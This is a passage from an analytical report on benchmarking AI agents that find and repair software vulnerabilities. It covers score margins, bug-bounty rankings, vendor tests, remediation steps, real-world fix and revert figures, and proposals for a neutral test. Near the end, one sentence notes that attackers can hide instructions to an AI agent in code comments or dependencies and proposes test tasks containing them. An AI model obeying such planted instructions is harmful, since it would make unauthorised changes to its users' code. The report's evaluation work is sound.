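On CVE-Bench's 40 tasks, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 15 points, so the agent's success rate on similar tasks could plausibly be from 35% to 65%. An 85% score on XBOW's 104 challenges has a margin of error of about 7 points. The formula is unreliable near 100%, but an agent that solves all 104 could still have a true success rate as low as about 97%.

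Snyk's 74.6% also has a margin of error of about 7 points. The 10.8-point rise between its two Opus scores has a margin of about 9 points if the scores are treated as independent, though the real margin is probably smaller because both versions attempted the same samples. Snyk observes that scores varied by only about a point between runs, but repeating a test on the same 143 samples cannot show how the result would change with a different 143.

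On CyberGym's 1,507 tasks, a 97% score has a margin of error of less than one percentage point, so the choice of tasks does not explain TrendAI's lead over Sangfor. Differences in the number of attempts or the scoring rules could still explain it, and a larger benchmark would not remove those differences.

### What a bug-bounty ranking measures

XBOW (2025) describes its own 104 challenges as artificial and says open-source web applications are usually smaller and simpler than large production systems. It therefore tested its agent on live systems by entering it on HackerOne, a platform that runs bug-bounty programmes and ranks participants. In these programmes, companies invite outsiders to attack their systems and pay for valid reports of vulnerabilities. XBOW says its agent reached the top ranks.

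The accepted reports are stronger evidence than a test that XBOW wrote and graded itself. The companies that accepted them had no stake in XBOW's sales, and the flaws were in real systems, so no model could have memorised the answers from a benchmark.

But a bounty ranking mainly rewards submitting many valid reports, so it depends on how many systems a participant attacks and how quickly. An agent that can scan hundreds of websites at once could outrank a person who finds more serious flaws on a few. As on the university network, nobody knows how many vulnerabilities the agent missed. The ranking also doesn't separate the agent's work from that of any people who choose its targets or check its reports. A high rank is therefore good evidence that the agent, with whatever help it had, can find real flaws at scale, but weak evidence of how thoroughly it would test one customer's system. It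 provides no evidence about whether the agent can repair the flaws it finds.

### The case for vendors' own tests

Vendors have reasons besides marketing to write their own tests. They can use private material, which models are less likely to have seen and which may resemble customers' systems more closely. For example, Microsoft reported in May 2026 that MDASH had found all 21 vulnerabilities planted in a private test driver, with no false alarms, as well as 96% of the confirmed vulnerabilities from the previous five years in one Windows component and all of those in another. These results may be more relevant to Windows users than a score on open-source programs, but outsiders cannot check them.

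Some vendors publish enough of their methods for readers to judge the result. Snyk lists its test's small size and use of single files among the limitations, and FireCompass reports its first attempts separately from its retries. In *Evaluating Autonomous Pentesting Tools*, NetSPI, which provides penetration tests, scores agents against its own junior testers on five web applications with 184 known findings. It goes further than the other two vendors by promising to publish the harness, budget and grading rules with every score.

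NetSPI's human results also provide a baseline for judging an agent's score. The junior testers' average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, ranged from 38.9% on one application to 71.2% on another. An agent that scored 50% on both would beat them on the first but fall well short on the second.

NetSPI also distinguishes between three ways of counting repeated attempts. The first counts only the best report, picked using the answer key, which no customer can do. The second combines the findings from all attempts, including false alarms. The third gives the agent a fixed total budget and requires it to submit a single report without seeing the answers, which is closest to what a customer would get. Even then, NetSPI controls the tasks, the grading and the people who serve as the standard.

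Customers can also run trials on their own code. This avoids the question of whether a public benchmark resembles that code, and lets customers give two products the same budget and information. The weakness is again the grading. AppSec Santa's writer, who used to take part in such trials for a vendor, recalls that customers accepted a repair once the scanner stopped reporting the flaw, and that nobody asked what happened to the repair afterwards.

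## What a neutral test of remediation products would require

The AIxCC final scored systems built for a contest, and CWE-bench ranks general-purpose models. No test described so far has an outside party run competing commercial remediation products on the same private tasks and grade the results. Nearly all of these tests also end once the agent has changed the code, which is only one step of remediation.

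### Steps that benchmarks leave out

An organisation that learns of a vulnerability first has to decide how urgent it is. It then changes its own code, upgrades a dependency or changes a setting. Once it has deployed the change, it confirms the flaw is gone and undoes the change if something breaks.

Urgency depends on more than the flaw. Czarniak (2026), in *Demystifying AI Exploits*, a guide from Google's security consultancy Mandiant, gives a sample formula:

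Score = 0.2V + 0.4A + 0.4T

V is the CVSS severity score multiplied by ten. A rates the affected machine, from 25 for an internal machine without sensitive data to 100 for an internet-facing machine with customer data. T rates the threat, from 25 for a theoretical attack to 100 for one that relevant attackers already use. Suppose a flaw has a CVSS score of 9.8 and a public proof of concept, which makes T 75. It scores 0.2 × 98 + 0.4 × 100 + 0.4 × 75 = 89.6 on the internet-facing machine and 0.2 × 98 + 0.4 × 25 + 0.4 × 75 = 59.6 on the internal one. The code is identical in both cases, so an agent that sees only the code cannot tell them apart.

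Repair benchmarks usually supply one project and require a patch, so they don't test whether a product can choose which flaws to fix first. Google Cloud advertises that CodeMender can rank flaws by running exploits against them, but an exploit shows only that an attack is possible and doesn't show what the company would lose.

Some reports in a real backlog are also false. According to AppSec Santa, the security company JFrog analyzed six advisories about the database program SQLite and believes a language model wrote them. The US vulnerability database rated all six critical, but one described a patch to a file that had not changed between the two versions in question. The right response to such a report is to leave the code alone. AIxCC awarded points for judging whether a bug report was correct, but most repair benchmarks assume that the flaw exists.

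Upgrading a dependency to a fixed version can break a program, because the new version may lack a function the program uses. BUMP, a 2024 benchmark from Sweden's KTH Royal Institute of Technology, contains 571 dependency updates that each broke a Java project. It tests whether a tool can get the project working again, but not whether the upgrade removed a vulnerability. CWE-bench's weakness types include unmaintained and vulnerable outside components. But the agents in Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues' tests had no internet access, so they could install a newer version only if the test environment already contained one.

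ITBench, which IBM released in 2025, may be the closest match for configuration. It tests agents on diagnosing and repairing faults in running systems and on carrying out compliance checks, but most of the faults are breakdowns rather than security holes. CWE-bench covers some weaknesses that a setting can cause, such as wrong file permissions, but the agents it tests edit a project's files rather than a live system.

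Deployment can take longer than writing the patch. According to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026), a Chrome fix takes one to two days from triage to release, but it doesn't take effect until the browser restarts. Meanwhile, attackers can use the fix in the public code to work out how to exploit the flaw. Some fixes never reach a release. Bressers (2026), in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, discusses security fixes that exist in a project's main code but not in the versions people install.

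A recent case in the programming language PHP shows how much work remediation can take beyond writing a patch. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (October 2026) reports that the security company Calif found a critical flaw with GPT-5.6 Sol, and that PHP's maintainers led the fixes and the release. The response took about two months. Other companies prepared protections before the flaw became public, a form of remediation that doesn't change PHP's code.

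The table shows the closest public tests for each step.

| Step | Closest public tests | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to fix | AIxCC's verdicts on bug reports | Ranking real flaws by the risk to one organisation |
| Changing code | CWE-bench, PatchBench, CyberGym-E2E and many others | Commercial products |
| Upgrading a dependency | BUMP, possibly a few CWE-bench tasks | Choosing a safe version and keeping the program working |
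| Changing configuration | ITBench, some CWE-bench tasks | Security settings on live systems |
| Deploying | ITBench, in part | Getting a security fix to every affected machine |
| Confirming the fix | The graders of repair benchmarks | Whether the agent itself can tell that a fix failed |
| Undoing a bad fix | None of the repair benchmarks | Noticing the damage and restoring the old version safely |

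### Records of fixes in real projects

Fixes in real projects could provide some of the evidence that benchmarks lack. The most useful figure would be a revert rate, the share of accepted fixes that developers later had to undo. AppSec Santa found no such figure for AI-written security fixes, even from universities. The table gives the main published figures, with a dash where the source gives no number.

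| Project | Date of figures | Flaws found or reported | AI-written patches | Fixes accepted or made | Later reverts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeMender, open-source projects | October 2025 | – | – | 72 | – |
| Chrome 149 and 150 | July 2026 | – | Drafts for most flaws | 1,072 | – |
| Claude Security, customers' own code | May 2026 | – | – | Over 2,100 | – |
| Project Daybreak | Undated | 858 | 263 | 143 | – |
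| Project Glasswing, open-source projects | November 2026 | 5,087 reported | – | 629 | – |

The figure of 72 comes from Google DeepMind, which said it had "upstreamed 72 security fixes" in six months (The Hacker News, 2025). Google DeepMind (2025) adds that people reviewed every patch before submission and that projects had accepted many of them. Calculating an acceptance rate would require the number of patches submitted, which these statements don't include. When Google connected CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz in July 2026, it again had engineers review each patch during the trial period. It also withholds patches from projects that restrict AI-written code. These precautions are sensible, but they mean that even a high acceptance rate would partly reflect the reviewers' work.

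Project Daybreak, OpenAI's security programme, has the most complete count. OpenAI reports that maintainers accepted 143 of 263 patches (54%). Some of the other 120 may still have been waiting for review. The closest figure to a revert rate is the 21 regressions that Trail of Bits confirmed among merged Patch the Planet submissions, at most about 16% of the patches reviewed. Some of these regressions were probably too minor to justify reverting the patch. Trail of Bits helped to produce the patches, so its review is not neutral, but no other programme in the table has published a comparable figure.

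#### Bugs found and bugs fixed

Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic and its partners use Claude Mythos Preview to search important software for flaws, has found flaws much faster than maintainers have fixed them. Anthropic (2026) lists 37,966 candidate flaws in open-source software as of November 2. Maintainers had received reports of 5,087 and patched 629, or about 12% of those reported.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 fixes, or 0.6% of all candidates. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that only 217 entries in Anthropic's public ledger have the status "fixed", while the 629 include every reported flaw that maintainers have since patched. The 12% is the fairer measure of how maintainers responded, because they had not yet received most of the candidates. Cornelißen also points out that VulnCheck sells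 vulnerability data.

Neither figure measures AI repair, because the count does not separate AI-written fixes from fixes that maintainers wrote. It is also unclear how many fixes had reached users. Anthropic's dashboard describes a patched flaw as one with a released fix, but the glossary in *About this dashboard* (2026) requires only that a patch "has landed", which can happen before the patch is released.

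Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers had asked for fewer reports. Claude Security customers moved faster, patching over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they were fixing their own code. Anthropic did not say how many of those fixes failed.

Some reports are also wrong. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and had yet to assess nine. A remediation agent that patched all 34 would have made at least 19 unnecessary changes to curl. These results are consistent with Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of reviewed findings were real, because that rate covers only findings that outside security firms had checked, and the scanner can send unchecked reports to projects that ask for them.

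If vendors published revert rates, a low rate would show that few patches caused obvious damage, but it wouldn't show that the patches removed the vulnerabilities. Developers only undo a fix after noticing that something is wrong, and the incomplete fix in plexus-utils lasted more than nine years. Vendors could make the figure more useful by counting all patches merged in a given month and reporting how many of them had been reverted or corrected after, for example, three months and a year.

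### Possible operators

Security companies have argued for years about who should test their products, so there are several models to draw on.

| Operator | Who pays | Who runs the product | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE's ATT&CK Evaluations | Participating vendors | Vendors set it up, and MITRE carries out the attacks | MITRE, with vendors free to add their own reading |
| Laboratories that follow the AMTSO standard | Varies, but the laboratory must disclose it | The laboratory | The laboratory, with vendors able to comment |
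| UK and US government AI institutes | Taxpayers | The institutes' staff | The institutes, within any agreement with the developer |
| CWE-bench | Apparently Collinear AI | Collinear AI, or anyone for the public tasks | Collinear AI, or anyone for the public tasks |

MITRE's ATT&CK Evaluations test products that detect intruders. MITRE imitates the methods of known attackers and publishes what each product detected, without ranking the products. Vendors pick out the results that favour them, and several can claim to have won the same round. Participation is voluntary, and in 2025 Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks withdrew, saying they wanted to concentrate on their products. Buyers therefore could not use that year's results to compare three of the largest vendors with the rest.

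A tester could avoid this problem by buying the products like any other customer, but licences often restrict testing. In 2017, the security company CrowdStrike went to court to stop a laboratory, NSS Labs, from publishing a test of its product. The court refused to block publication, but few laboratories can afford such a lawsuit.

The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO) sets rules for product tests but does not run them. Its standard requires a laboratory to announce its test plan, disclose its funding and conflicts of interest, and let vendors comment. The weakness is that AMTSO's members include vendors. In 2018, NSS Labs sued AMTSO and three vendors, alleging that they had conspired to avoid tests outside the standard, but it later dropped the case. Disclosure rules like AMTSO's would suit remediation products well, provided that vendors could not veto a result.

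Government institutes have public funding and no product to sell. The UK's AISI already runs frontier models on private cyber ranges, but those ranges test attack rather than remediation. In 2025, its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It didn't need DeepSeek's help because anyone can download the models. Most remediation products run on the vendor's servers, so an institute would need the vendor's consent or an ordinary customer account to test them.

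The technical design of CWE-bench comes closest to what a neutral test requires. Collinear AI, which produces the ranking, sells evaluations, training data and simulated environments to companies that build AI. It has no remediation product in the ranking, but the developers whose models it ranks are potential customers, and a difficult private benchmark is good advertising for its environments. These interests are weaker than a vendor's interest in its own score, but an outside audit of the private tasks would still help.

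The most workable arrangement may be for a public body to own the tasks and publish the results, while a laboratory runs the products under AMTSO-style disclosure rules. Vendors could help cover the cost by paying a fixed fee that does not depend on the outcome.

### Requirements

The faults in earlier tests suggest eight requirements:

1. Held-out tasks. No vendor should see them in advance, and contracts should stop vendors and model providers from keeping them afterwards.
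2. Coverage of the whole job. Some tasks should require an upgrade, a new setting or a rollback, and some reports should be false.
3. Equal budgets. Every product should get the same information, time and money, and the tester should publish every run.
4. Checks of both security and function. The grader should use several exploits and tests of normal behaviour, and experts should read a sample of the patches that pass.
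5. A disclosed harness. The report should name the product version, models and settings, which should match what customers can buy.
6. Counted errors. Broken features, new flaws, needless changes and refusals should all appear beside the number of fixes.
7. Refreshed tasks. New tasks should replace old ones regularly, with some kept to measure progress.
8. A right to publish. Vendors should agree before the test that they can comment on the results but not withhold them.

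The first requirement is harder to meet for products than for models that a tester can download. When a product runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor receives every test task. Even CWE-bench sends its private code to the model providers, because its agents reach their models over the internet. Czarniak advises companies to make providers agree to keep none of their data, and a tester could demand the same. A tester who doubts that vendors will comply can retire each task after one use, which is safer but expensive.

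Agents given equal time can spend very different amounts. In CWE-bench, which gave every agent the same time, the most expensive cost nearly 100 times as much per attempt as the cheapest. A strict spending limit instead favours cheap models, as the $10 limit in CyberGym-E2E did. Testing at two or three spending levels would let a small company and a bank each find the result that fits its budget.

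The tasks must also include flaws that are hard to grade. Test builders may favor memory errors because crashes are easy to detect. Czarniak points out that many flaws in business software depend on what users should be allowed to do. A grader can check repairs to these flaws only if the builders write down the permissions first. Czarniak also warns that attackers can hide instructions to an AI agent in code comments or dependencies. A few tasks should contain such instructions, because a remediation agent usually has permission to change code.

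Counting errors can reverse a ranking. Suppose two products each receive 100 reports, some of them false. Product A makes 65 changes, of which 50 are correct fixes and 15 are harmful or unnecessary. Product B makes 40 changes, all correct. If a correct fix is worth 1 and a bad change costs h, the scores are

A = 50 − 15h and B = 40

Product B is better whenever h is more than two-thirds. A hospital that can't risk an outage might set h at 5, while a company with good tests and an easy way to undo changes might set it at 0.2. The tester should therefore publish the separate counts so that buyers can apply their own weights.

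### Objections and replies

#### Cost

A fair test needs many tasks, and people have to write them. If two products each solve a share p of n tasks, treating the results as independent, the number needed to detect a difference of d with 95% confidence is roughly

n = 2p(1 − p) × (1.96 / d)²

If products succeed on about 65% of tasks, detecting a 10-point difference between two of them takes about 175 tasks, and detecting a 5-point difference takes about 700. Each task in the Illinois CVE-Bench took 5 to 24 hours to build. At that rate, 700 tasks would take 3,500 to 16,800 hours, or about two to nine years of full-time work for one person. Repair tasks would add to this because they also need tests that normal features still work.

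A smaller test of 175 tasks would still be useful, because buyers mainly need to know about large differences. It would take one person between six months and a little over two years. Even fewer tasks may be enough, since comparing products task by task on the same tasks usually reduces the number needed. Model fees would be small compared with the cost of that work. At $4 an attempt, close to the highest average in CWE-bench, four attempts at each task would cost $2,800, though commercial products may charge more.

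#### Products tuned to the test

Vendors will prepare for any test that affects sales. MITRE announces which attackers it will imitate, so vendors can practise against them. Keeping tasks private and refreshing them limits this preparation. Using a wide range of tasks makes the remaining preparation less harmful, because a vendor that improves its repairs across 185 types of weakness has probably improved its product. The greater danger is that a vendor submits a configuration that customers never receive. Buying the product through an ordinary account, or repeating part of the test later without notice, would help expose this.

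#### Differing customer environments

No test can reproduce every customer's systems, and Wheeler notes that AI is weak at applying specific local context. Czarniak observes that company documents are often outdated or contradictory, so they don't fully solve the problem.

A tester could build a few contrasting environments, such as a small online shop, a hospital network and a large company with old software. Each would include a list of machines, a description of the data they hold and some outdated documents. The tester would publish separate results for each environment, because an average could obscure the fact that a product works well in the shop but breaks the hospital's records system. A customer could use those results to choose two or three products, then try them on a copy of its own systems with the same rules for budgets and errors. This process would not predict every failure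 after deployment, but it would remove much of the guesswork from comparing vendors' figures.
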